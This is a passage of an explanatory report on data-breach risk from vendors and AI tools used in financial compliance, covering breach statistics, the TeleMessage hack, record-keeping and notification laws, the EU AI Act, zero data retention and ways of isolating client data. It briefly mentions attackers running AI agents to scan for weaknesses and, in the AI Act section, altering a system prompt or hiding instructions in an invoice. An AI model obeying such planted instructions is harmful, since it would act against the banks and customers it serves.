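The first two rows show the case for pooling. A small firm has an expected loss of $1 million a year, so it won't pay $4 million to halve it, while a vendor can spread the cost over 100 clients. This comparison exaggerates the vendor's advantage, because a small firm can switch on a second login step for almost nothing. The last two rows show how the advantage shrinks as more of the harm falls on other people. If the firms keep their own copies of the data, the vendor's losses come on top of the 10 million in the first row.

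*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that L is the loss to the firm itself. Harm to the carpenter counts only if the vendor loses money because of it, through a court, a regulator or departing clients. A liability cap like IDScan.net's limits what clients can claim. Losing those clients could cost a vendor far more, but no vendor can lose more than it is worth. A start-up worth $40 million that holds data whose exposure could cause $1 billion of harm is therefore in the bottom row, regardless of its contract terms.

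### Third-party and AI-related breaches

Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in its 2026 report. The share was lower in finance (34%) and health care (32%), and higher among small and medium-sized businesses (55%). The overall share was 15% two editions earlier and 30% in the previous one, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

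The arithmetic above would also give about half in the long run if vendors held copies in addition to the clients' own and those copies were just as risky. The match shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Verizon's category is much wider than stolen vendor copies. It includes flaws in third-party software, so a breach at a firm that failed to patch a bought product on its own computers can count.

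Some of the rise may also come from how Verizon collects its data. Its cases come from almost a hundred contributors, who change from year to year, and for this edition it gathered more material in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One campaign against a supplier can affect many of its clients. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) mentions Verizon's own textbook example, the attack through Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft. In the 100-firm example, the vendor would account for none of the breaches in most years and about 98% of them in its one bad year, so a jump between two editions is weak evidence of a trend. A sample that contains only breaches also can't show how likely a firm with a vendor is to have one.

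IBM's study has the same limitation. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% of 600 organisations a year earlier (American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*). Companies were adopting AI quickly in that period, so the rise could mean that AI systems had become easier to attack or just that there were more of them. The figures also aren't limited to compliance tools.

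IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This often-cited figure is based on about 78 organisations, and it would be more informative if IBM had also checked how many companies without an incident lacked the same controls. IBM also found in 2026 that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", but this describes the attackers' tools, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware, not the kind of system that held the stolen data.

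### The attacks of autumn 2026

Verizon's data ends in October 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, so neither covers autumn 2026, when attacks seem to have increased sharply. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, so the earlier statement about exploitation may already have been out of date.

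*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses, originally built for authorised security tests. They ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good practice would prevent nearly everything it had observed. The tools are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. But the NCSC warned that an AI agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

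Easier attacks strengthen the arguments both for and against pooling. A small firm's million records might not have been worth attacking when an intrusion took an expert several days, but they might be now. That strengthens the case for handing the data to a competent specialist, if the firm then deletes its own copy. But a forgotten key at a vendor may expose every client's data.

Japan's privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times as many per day. Reports from April to mid-October covered some 260 million people, roughly twice the country's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the total counts many people more than once and leaves out telecommunications and financial firms, including the banks that buy anti-money-laundering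 tools.

According to *Double Trouble* (2026), 588 of the 830 October incidents affected fewer than 100,000 people each, while four affected more than 10 million each. Those four exposed over 40 million records in total, and the 588 smaller ones exposed fewer than 59 million, probably far fewer. *Double Trouble* also reports that many of the attacks are generally attributed to AI tools, which is a belief rather than a measurement. It adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so if each client files its own report, the 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks.

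A separate survey by the Japanese firm MM Research Institute found that breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses, such as e-mail distribution and customer analysis, stayed below ten a month until the summer and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026)). The institute believes attackers are deliberately choosing services where personal data is concentrated. That would support the worry about large data stores, though attacks of every kind were rising at the time. On 13 November, a single attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. Vendors accounted for about a fifth of November's breaches, but probably for a much larger share of the companies affected.

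### Patrick Opet's letter to suppliers

Large buyers had complained about this concentration well before that autumn. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (April 2025), Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, objected to software as a service, where the supplier runs the program on its own computers and clients connect over the internet. He argued that this is often the only way to buy software now, so companies depend on a small number of providers, and an attack on one can spread to its customers. In the past each company ran its own copy with its own defences, which limited the size of any one breach.

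Opet's argument matches the 100-firm example, and he is right about the very large losses. He probably makes the past look safer than it was, since companies that ran their own copies of a program also shared its flaws. He also gives little evidence. He wrote that the bank's suppliers had suffered "a number of incidents" in three years and that the bank had cut off some suppliers, but he gave no count.

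Opet also complained about how suppliers connect to a client's systems. Banks used to keep outside connections separate from their internal data, but a modern service often gets a token that gives it direct access. His example was an AI tool that organises calendars and has read-only access to company e-mail, so anyone who breaks into the tool can read the e-mail. Cursor's read-only key led to a similar problem eighteen months later.

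Opet asked suppliers for secure default settings and continuous evidence that their controls work, instead of yearly compliance checks. He also recommended giving clients more control, for example by running the supplier's software in the client's own cloud account. He urged other companies to reject risky integrations until something better is available.

The letter got a lot of attention at that spring's RSA Conference, a large security event, and for months afterwards (Shashoua, 2025, *Third-Party Risk Alarm*). SC Media's commentary *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve* said that it expressed a frustration many security leaders already felt. Even replies from the suppliers' side conceded much of the point. TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience* argued that large companies had spent years strengthening their own defences, and that criminals had moved to their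 vendors in response. If so, some of the risk that worries Opet is a side effect of banks protecting themselves successfully.

In *JP Morgan Warns Suppliers of SaaS Risks in Open Letter* (2025), Plenitude Consulting, which specialises in financial crime compliance, called outside suppliers crucial to that work but accepted that they bring hidden dependencies on further companies. After the IDScan.net breach, Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, raised the same concern about identity checks, where a few vendors serve a whole industry.

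JPMorgan can run a supplier's software itself and pay people to defend it, but a bank with 40 employees would struggle to do either. If the smaller bank followed Opet's advice and turned down a monitoring tool that required direct access to its accounts, it would still have a legal duty to look for money laundering. Its own staff would have to do that work, on systems that may be easier to break into than the vendor's.

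## Laws on keeping, protecting and outsourcing regulated data

A small bank required to monitor payments for money laundering must also keep records of what it finds. Some laws set a minimum number of years for keeping such records, while others require firms to hold as little personal data as possible and to delete it once they no longer need it. A firm may be fined if it deletes records too early, but the more data it keeps, the more a breach could expose.

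### How long firms must keep records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets how long brokers must keep records. eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text as of July 2026 in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Banks follow rules under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers reports on suspicious customers, eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* sets the general retention period, and eCFR's *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* covers payment records.

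| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Core financial records, such as ledgers | Brokers | Six years |
| Business communications, including internal ones | Brokers | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened and kept an account | Brokers | Six years after the account closes |
| Reports generated to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts | Brokers | 18 months, or the broker can reproduce them on request |
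| Suspicious activity reports and supporting documents | Banks | Five years after filing |
| Other Bank Secrecy Act records, such as those of transfers of $3,000 or more | Banks | Five years |

The broker rule also affects how many copies exist. A broker that keeps electronic records must have a backup system or another way to reach the records if the main system fails. It must also either store them in a form that nobody can erase or log every change and deletion so that it can recreate the original.

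The rule is more flexible about reports on unusual account activity, which are similar to a monitoring tool's alerts. Instead of storing them, a broker may regenerate them from historical data when a regulator asks. If it has changed the system so much that it can't reproduce a report in any format, it must hand over the settings it used. A broker with a fixed scoring model could therefore store fewer outputs. This would be harder with a language model, because the wording or even the conclusion of an alert may change when it is regenerated.

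Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed number of years. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but this right doesn't apply where another law requires the organisation to keep it. For example, EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep customer documents and payment records, generally for five years after the customer relationship ends, and then normally to delete them.

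The United States has no general federal equivalent, but New York's Department of Financial Services requires the firms it licenses to dispose of non-public information they no longer need, unless another law requires them to keep it.

A duty to keep a record doesn't extend to every copy of it, which narrows the conflict. If the carpenter's bank files a report about her on 1 June 2026, it must keep the report and its supporting documents until 1 June 2031. The rule doesn't require the vendor to keep the report in the tool's memory, repeat it in a log or train a model on it. Under the GDPR, a bank would need a separate justification for each of those uses.

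The US customer identification rule requires a bank to record a description of the identity document it relied on, including its type, number and dates, but doesn't require a picture. A bank that stores infrared and ultraviolet scans of a customer's driving licence therefore keeps much more than this rule demands. After the IDScan.net breach, members of Congress urged identity firms to hold less data. Arlazarov (2026) argued in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that third parties should need to receive and store less identity data.

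Firms still have reasons to keep too much data. They may not know in advance which documents will count as support for a report, and a bank can't recreate one it has deleted. An examiner may notice a missing record at the next inspection, whereas an unnecessary copy causes almost no problems unless somebody steals it.

### Why a leaked suspicious activity report does special harm

A bank must file a report when it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves criminal money, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or has no lawful purpose that the bank can find. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. The bank doesn't have to prove its suspicion, so some of the people it reports will be innocent.

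Federal regulations (eCFR) forbid a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents from disclosing a suspicious activity report or "any information that would reveal the existence" of one. If somebody subpoenas a report, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Brokers are under the same ban (eCFR), and FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) clarified how it applies to financial firms and to government. A vendor that drafts these reports for a bank may well count as its agent.

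The payments behind a report don't have the same protection as the fact that it was filed. The bank may disclose the payments in some circumstances, as long as nobody involved learns of the report. A stolen table of the carpenter's payments is an ordinary leak of financial data, but a field reading "report filed" next to her customer number reveals that a report exists. Compliance AI can put this protected information in places that don't look like case files. If a vendor trains a model to predict which customers the bank will report, the column of correct answers in the training set reveals the existence of every report.

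Besides tipping off launderers, such a leak can hurt innocent customers. The carpenter's bank can't tell her whether it reported her, so she can't correct its mistake, yet a thief can show the accusation to her clients or her landlord. The bank also can't safely reassure her when no report exists, because customers who didn't get the same reassurance could infer that they had been reported.

The ban also complicates the bank's response to a breach. The bank will usually have to tell the carpenter that someone has stolen her data, but it can't tell her that a report about her was among the files. If it writes only to people named in reports, and newspapers have already described what the thieves took, anyone who gets a letter can infer that a report named them. The bank could send the same description of the stolen data to everyone whose data the tool held, though many would worry about a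 theft that may not have included their records. It would be sensible to consult FinCEN before sending anything.

### TeleMessage: an archive that could read encrypted chats

Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms billions of dollars because staff discussed business on messaging apps that their employers didn't archive. JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million in 2021. One way to comply is to give staff a version of the app that saves a copy of each message. The Israeli company TeleMessage sold such versions of Signal and other apps, and marketed them as a way to meet record-keeping rules, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Smarsh, an archiving company in Oregon, bought TeleMessage in 2024.

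TeleMessage's product was an archive, not an AI, but it held the kind of messages that surveillance tools search. The company became widely known in spring 2025, when a photograph showed Mike Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser, using TeleMessage's version of Signal in a cabinet meeting. Two days later, an anonymous hacker told the journalist and security researcher Micah Lee that they had broken into the company. Cox and Lee (2025) reported the breach on 4 May in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*.

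Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the participants' devices can decrypt it. TeleMessage's app stored the decrypted messages in a database on the phone and then sent readable copies to the company's server. The company had advertised "end-to-end encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive". In *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*, Lee (2025) analysed the app's public source code and found that TeleMessage could read its customers' chats.

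The hacker said the break-in took 15 to 20 minutes and "wasn't much effort at all" (Dissent, 2025, *How the Signal Knockoff App TeleMessage Got Hacked in 20 Minutes*). A configuration mistake let anyone on the internet get a copy of the archive server's working memory, which held whatever the server was handling at the time, including readable messages. Comma Compliance reports that it also held usernames and passwords. Encrypting the stored archive would not have prevented this, because the messages were already readable when they reached the server.

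A second hacker got in on 5 May, according to Lee (2025), in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*. Three days later the flaw was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-47729. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. On 19 May DDoSecrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked material, announced that it had 410 gigabytes of memory copies taken on 4 May. They contained messages, timestamps, and the names of senders, recipients and groups. DDoSecrets gave access only to journalists and researchers, because the data included personal details and conversations unrelated to government or corporate conduct (SC Media).

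The 410 gigabytes came from thousands of copies of one server's memory, which would contain a lot of program data and probably many repeats, so the total isn't a measure of how many messages leaked. The full archive may have been much larger than what passed through memory that day. Lee later found hundreds of customers named in the data, including the Washington DC police, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and JPMorgan. JPMorgan's security chief had criticised suppliers' security in an open letter the month before the breach. A customer's name in the data doesn't prove that its messages were there too.

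The SEC's rule requires the broker to produce readable copies for regulators, but it didn't require TeleMessage to hold readable messages. The app could have encrypted each message with a key that only the broker held, so that TeleMessage stored text it couldn't read. This would have been less convenient for customers, because the company couldn't have searched the archive for them.

An AI that reviews staff messages needs readable text. It would also create new data, such as call transcripts, a searchable index, alerts with written reasons and perhaps a risk score for each employee. The people who obtained TeleMessage's memory copies had to search them for anything interesting, and Lee wrote and published software to help researchers do this (Lee (2025), in *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked*). A thief with a surveillance tool's alerts could skip most of that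 work, because the tool would already have picked out the messages that looked most like misconduct.

### Who answers when a vendor fails

A client firm usually remains responsible for its vendor, whatever their contract says. Under the SEC's rule, hiring an outside company does not relieve a broker of its duty to keep records. The outside company must normally give the SEC a written undertaking that the records belong to the broker and that regulators can examine or obtain them. The undertaking does not include a promise to protect the records from theft.

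Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025, a firm also stays fully responsible when it buys technology services. The firm must keep a register of its contracts for these services. Each contract must specify where the supplier processes data and require it to help in an incident. Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, mostly large cloud, data and technology providers. A start-up that drafts suspicious activity reports is unlikely to be designated soon, although it may well use a designated provider's cloud.

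New York's cybersecurity rule requires financial firms to check vendors before hiring them and to reassess them periodically. In most cases a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign an annual statement on whether it complied. The state's October 2024 guidance on AI added no duties. In it, the state warned that AI products often collect large amounts of non-public information, which attracts attackers, and that every supplier involved gives them another possible way in. In further guidance in October 2025, the state stressed that firms can't delegate responsibility to a vendor and recommended that contracts specify whether the vendor may train AI on the firm's data. IDScan.net's own contract documents were inconsistent on this last point.

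US health law puts more of the burden on the vendor. Under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, a company that handles patient records for a hospital or health insurer is a "business associate". The term also covers subcontractors and cloud hosts that store encrypted records without the key. The government can penalise a business associate directly for failing to protect the records. The hospital must have a suitable contract with its vendor, but it is generally liable for the vendor's violations only if the vendor acted as its agent.

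The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank is normally the controller and its vendor the processor. The vendor may use the data only on the bank's documented instructions, needs the bank's permission to hire subprocessors, and must impose the same data protection duties on them. If a subprocessor, such as the vendor's inference provider, fails to meet those duties, the vendor is liable to the bank. If the bank and the vendor are both responsible for a breach, anyone harmed by it can claim full compensation from either one, which can then recover the other's share.

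A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If it trained a model on a customer's case without the bank's instructions, it couldn't defend itself by claiming to be only a processor.

### Notification deadlines

The table gives the deadlines in force at the end of 2025. Regulation S-P is the SEC's privacy rule for brokers and some other financial firms. Larger firms have had to meet its deadlines since December 2025.

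| Rules | Vendor tells client | Client tells authority | Client tells people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Without undue delay | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| DORA | As agreed in the contract | For a major incident, within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware, with fuller reports later | Without undue delay, if it affects clients' financial interests |
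| New York | As agreed in the contract | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred, including at a vendor; 24 hours after paying a ransom | 30 days after discovery, under the state's general breach law |
| HIPAA | At most 60 days after discovery | At most 60 days after discovery if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise once a year | At most 60 days after discovery |
| Regulation S-P | 72 hours after becoming aware | No such duty in this rule | 30 days after becoming aware |

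Each of these deadlines runs from when someone discovers or assesses an incident, not from when the theft happens, so none of them would have shortened the months in which IDScan.net's intruder went unnoticed.

A vendor that is slow to report a breach can also delay the start of its client's notification period. European data protection authorities generally consider a controller aware of a breach at its processor once the processor has told it. Under HIPAA, a vendor could take up to 60 days to tell a hospital, which could then take up to 60 more to tell its patients, for a total of 120 days. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach. Both must act without unreasonable delay, so these are outer limits, but patients might still wait months to be notified while thieves sell their records.

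Regulation S-P deals better with delays like Fireworks' delay in warning Notion about customer data. A broker must ensure that its vendor reports within 72 hours any unauthorised access to a system holding customer information. The 72 hours start even if the vendor doesn't yet know which customers' files the intruder read.

Proposals pending at the end of 2025 would change two of the entries. The European Commission had proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring firms to notify the authorities only of high-risk breaches. The US health department had proposed requiring business associates to tell their clients within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. Firms should check whether either proposal has become law before they copy a deadline into a contract.

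### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

The first part would cover someone who rewrote a system prompt like Lilli's or hid instructions in an invoice. It fits the theft of stored records less well. The article mentions confidentiality attacks only among weaknesses specific to AI, so it seems concerned more with extracting data from a model than with stealing a database key. The GDPR's general duty to protect personal data covers the theft of stored records anyway. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies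 further legal problems and gaps in these provisions.

The requirement probably won't apply to most compliance AI, because the act has a closed list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anti-money-laundering tools are outside the list unless they are both linked to and intended for judging whether a person is creditworthy. The law firm William Fry reads the draft the same way. If the carpenter's bank bought one system to score her for both money laundering and a loan, that system could be high-risk. Her being self-employed wouldn't change that, because the draft treats sole traders as natural persons.

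Tools that compare a customer's face with their passport photo only to confirm their identity are outside too. The draft is less clear about tools that also search a watchlist. One example treats a border gate that checks a traveller's face against both the passport and a criminal database as remote identification, which is high-risk. In another, the identification isn't remote when people knowingly step up to a scanner that checks them against a list of terrorism suspects, because they are actively involved. Either example could apply to an app that asks customers for a selfie and then searches for known criminals.

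Surveillance of staff is excluded from the list if an employer uses it only to meet legal duties, such as those on market abuse. A bank that also used the surveillance alerts in annual appraisals would lose this exclusion. Audit automation isn't on the list.

These readings could change. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but it has no formal timetable for adopting it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

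As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet bind any compliance tool. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment left the GDPR's duties in place.

Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore release a combined anti-money-laundering and credit tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new banks for years without meeting Article 15.

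## Design choices that limit what one breach can expose

Most data protection laws require firms to secure regulated data but let them choose how to design their systems. A bank and its vendor can hold less data, separate it, encrypt it or restrict what each credential can open. These measures stop different kinds of attacker, and each has a drawback.

### Holding less data

The simplest way to protect a scan of a driving licence is to delete it after checking it. In this design, known as verify and discard, the software returns a verdict and keeps at most a short record, such as the date, the document type and the result. If the check is done locally and a company never receives the images, a breach of that company can't expose them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *OCR Studio sets out four principles for zero-trust KYC* that the vendor OCR Studio argues for local checks and for transferring less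 identity data.

Deletion gives less protection against an intruder who stays for a long time. If a vendor keeps scans for R days and an intruder spends T days copying everything stored there, the intruder gets R + T days' worth of scans. The intruder at IDScan.net had access for 151 days, which would yield 516 days' worth with a one-year retention period and 181 with a 30-day one. Cutting retention from 30 days to eight hours would protect only about another 30 days' worth, because nearly all the stolen scans would have been made during the intrusion. Catching the intruder within a week would help much more, limiting the total to 37 days' worth even with 30-day retention.

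Discarding scans also means the business can't recheck them when investigators learn of a new kind of forgery, and it has less evidence if a customer denies having rented the car. The vendor loses training data too. If the vendor keeps some scans for training, differential privacy can limit what the trained model reveals about them, but the stored scans remain exposed.

A tool that has to remember customers can store tokens in place of identifiers. A token is a random code that stands for a real value, such as a customer's Social Security number. A separate, better guarded database, called a vault, records which token belongs to whom. A thief who has the tool's tables but not the vault can't match the tokens to customers.

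Random tokens are safer than plain hashes, which are calculated from the identifier. If a state's licence numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a thief with one graphics processor can hash them all in under a second and see which ones match the stolen hashes. IDScan.net's option to hash licence numbers would be open to this attack unless the company mixes a secret key into the calculation. Neither tokens nor hashes hide anything in a picture of a licence or in a note about a barn conversion. A bank also still needs real names to check its customers against sanctions lists.

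Digital credentials can reduce the data a business receives. Mobile driving licences in some US states, and the identity wallets that EU countries are introducing, let a customer prove a single fact about herself. The issuing authority lists facts about her, pairs each with a different random number, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. When a cannabis shop asks whether she is over 21, her phone sends only "over 21: yes" and the matching random number. The shop's software hashes the two together, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. It can't work out the other facts because it doesn't have their random numbers. The phone also signs a one-off challenge from the shop, so a thief can't reuse a copy of the data.

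A breach at that shop's vendor would expose very little about her. But if the phone shows the same signed list everywhere, two shops can compare records and recognise her, so the authority has to issue many lists or use more advanced cryptography. Shops must still accept plastic cards from everyone else. A US bank also can't open an account using only one fact, because it needs a name, address, date of birth and identification number. In Australia, organisations can use the government's digital ID system to confirm a registered person's identity, which reduces their need to store documents, according to Ground Labs' *The KYC confusion where privacy and identity collide*. Some of the data is then concentrated with the government instead.

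### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention, Fireworks' default for ordinary inference, applies the same principle to prompts and answers. The largest AI companies don't usually make it the default. OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and clients need its approval to have their content excluded from those logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, which the company enables separately for each client organisation. Both companies list exceptions to these arrangements.

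| What the client uses or sends | What Anthropic keeps despite zero retention | What OpenAI keeps despite zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | The files, until the client deletes them or they expire | The files, until the client deletes them or they expire |
| Batches of requests for later processing | The batch, for 29 days | The batch, until the client deletes it |
| Agents that run on the provider's computers | Transcripts, until the client deletes them | Stored agent data, until the client deletes it |
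| Material that safety software flags | Prompts and answers, for up to two years | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |
| The most capable models | Prompts and answers for 30 days, unless the client has a special arrangement | Depends on the model, because OpenAI can withdraw zero retention after written notice |

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not necessarily the text they examined. OpenAI can turn text into embeddings without keeping the text, but it keeps any search index it hosts until the client deletes it.

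A client can lose the protection of zero retention by accident. Suppose the carpenter's vendor has zero retention at Anthropic, and one of its developers starts processing alerts in overnight batches. Batch processing falls outside zero retention, and Anthropic warns clients not to rely on its API to block such features, so the batch may run normally while the carpenter's record stays on Anthropic's servers for 29 days. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data, most requests that use an ineligible feature are rejected. That arrangement doesn't require Anthropic to delete everything immediately, and relies on encryption, access controls and logs instead.

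Zero retention also covers only the provider's copy. The vendor may log the same prompts, and companies often want long records for their own oversight. Anthropic's Compliance API provides transcripts from some apps on users' computers, and these are kept for six years by default where zero retention isn't in force. A compliance feature can therefore create another large data store.

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for its most capable models, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Clients could keep their old terms on older models, but a vendor that had promised banks zero retention could not switch to the newest model without breaking that promise. The rule also covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes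 a temporary exemption for eligible clients that the company can withdraw.

Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some misuse, such as the theft of clients' credentials, becomes visible only across many requests, sessions and accounts. The argument has some force, because a provider that keeps no data has little to search when a client asks what a thief did with its key. But Anthropic found that many regulated businesses had difficulty using models under those retention terms.

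Both companies now offer ways to monitor usage without holding readable prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company designed with more than 100 clients, including the largest US banks. The client can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse and sends warnings to the client's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that client-owned storage, client-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a vendor that has signed up may not have switched on all three. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the client pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

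OpenAI previewed a comparable system in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk, not the prompts. Content stays on the client's systems or, in another version, on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that only the client holds.

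These systems move the logs to the client's cloud but don't get rid of them. An intruder at the AI company no longer finds many clients' prompts in one place, but the bank's cloud now holds an extra store that an intruder there could find. The AI company's software also needs to read that store, so the design depends heavily on how the client limits access. Uber's arrangement with Fireworks had the same basic structure, with a store in the client's cloud that an outside company's program could open.

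### When a court stops deletion

A court can override a client's deletion schedule without the client's consent. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a court ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to most ChatGPT plans and to API clients without a zero-retention agreement, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or requests under zero retention.

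In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the parties agreed that OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs for accounts linked to dozens of web domains named by the publishers. In October 2025, it was holding data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

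Those restrictions make theft less likely, but a business that had expected its prompts to be deleted after 30 days now had stored copies it couldn't delete. Willison thought paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order didn't affect. The order didn't apply to prompts that OpenAI had never stored. Because a court can block deletion, zero retention gives stronger protection than a promise to delete after a month, at least for the features it covers.

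### Separating clients from one another

Vendors can store a customer's remaining data on a platform shared with other customers or on separate systems. They usually offer some of these four arrangements.

| Deployment | Who holds administrator access | What a break-in at the vendor may reach | Main cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | The vendor's engineers | Every client's data | Usually the cheapest |
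| Dedicated instance in the vendor's cloud account | The vendor's engineers, often through one central system | One client's data, or everyone's through the central system | Higher fees and sometimes slower updates |
| Vendor's software in the client's cloud account | The client's engineers, and the vendor as far as the client allows | Whatever the vendor's access opens | Cloud charges and skilled staff |
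| Software and model on the client's premises | The client's engineers, unless the vendor has remote access for support | Nothing directly, but the vendor's updates can carry an attack | Hardware, maintenance and a smaller choice of models |

On a shared platform, ordinary software keeps clients apart. Each record has a label that identifies its client, and every search must be limited to the right client's label. A programmer who forgets this limit once can expose one bank's cases to another. Shared systems can also mix up clients without an attack. In September 2025, a fault in Google's Vertex AI service sent a limited number of answers from certain outside companies' models to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025).

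A dedicated instance gives each client its own database and servers, so a missing client label can't mix up two banks' data. It offers less protection against stolen engineer credentials, because if the vendor updates 100 instances from one central system, anyone who controls that system may be able to access all 100.

Running the software in the bank's own cloud account lets the bank see and revoke the vendor's access, although the cloud company still controls the physical machines. This arrangement only helps if the bank keeps the vendor's access narrow. The licences that thieves read at Uber were already in Uber's own cloud. The arrangement also separates one client's data from another's, but permission-aware retrieval is needed to limit what each analyst within a bank can see.

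Running everything on the bank's premises removes the vendor's standing access. However, the bank's own staff have to install patches quickly, and the bank will mostly be limited to open-weight models, because the leading AI companies seldom let clients host their best models themselves. Attackers can also still reach the bank through the vendor's software updates. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it on systems they ran themselves.

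For an outside model, the sales channel can determine who holds the prompts. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and the 30-day logs for the newest models stay in Amazon's environment. If it buys the same model through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. A vendor might switch channels for a better price without realising that this also changes who stores the prompts.

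### Encryption and who holds the keys

Vendors often say they encrypt data "at rest", meaning on disk. Typically, each file has its own key, and a key service holds a master key that unlocks the file keys. When a program requests a file, the key service checks that the program's account has permission before unlocking the file key, and the program then receives readable data.

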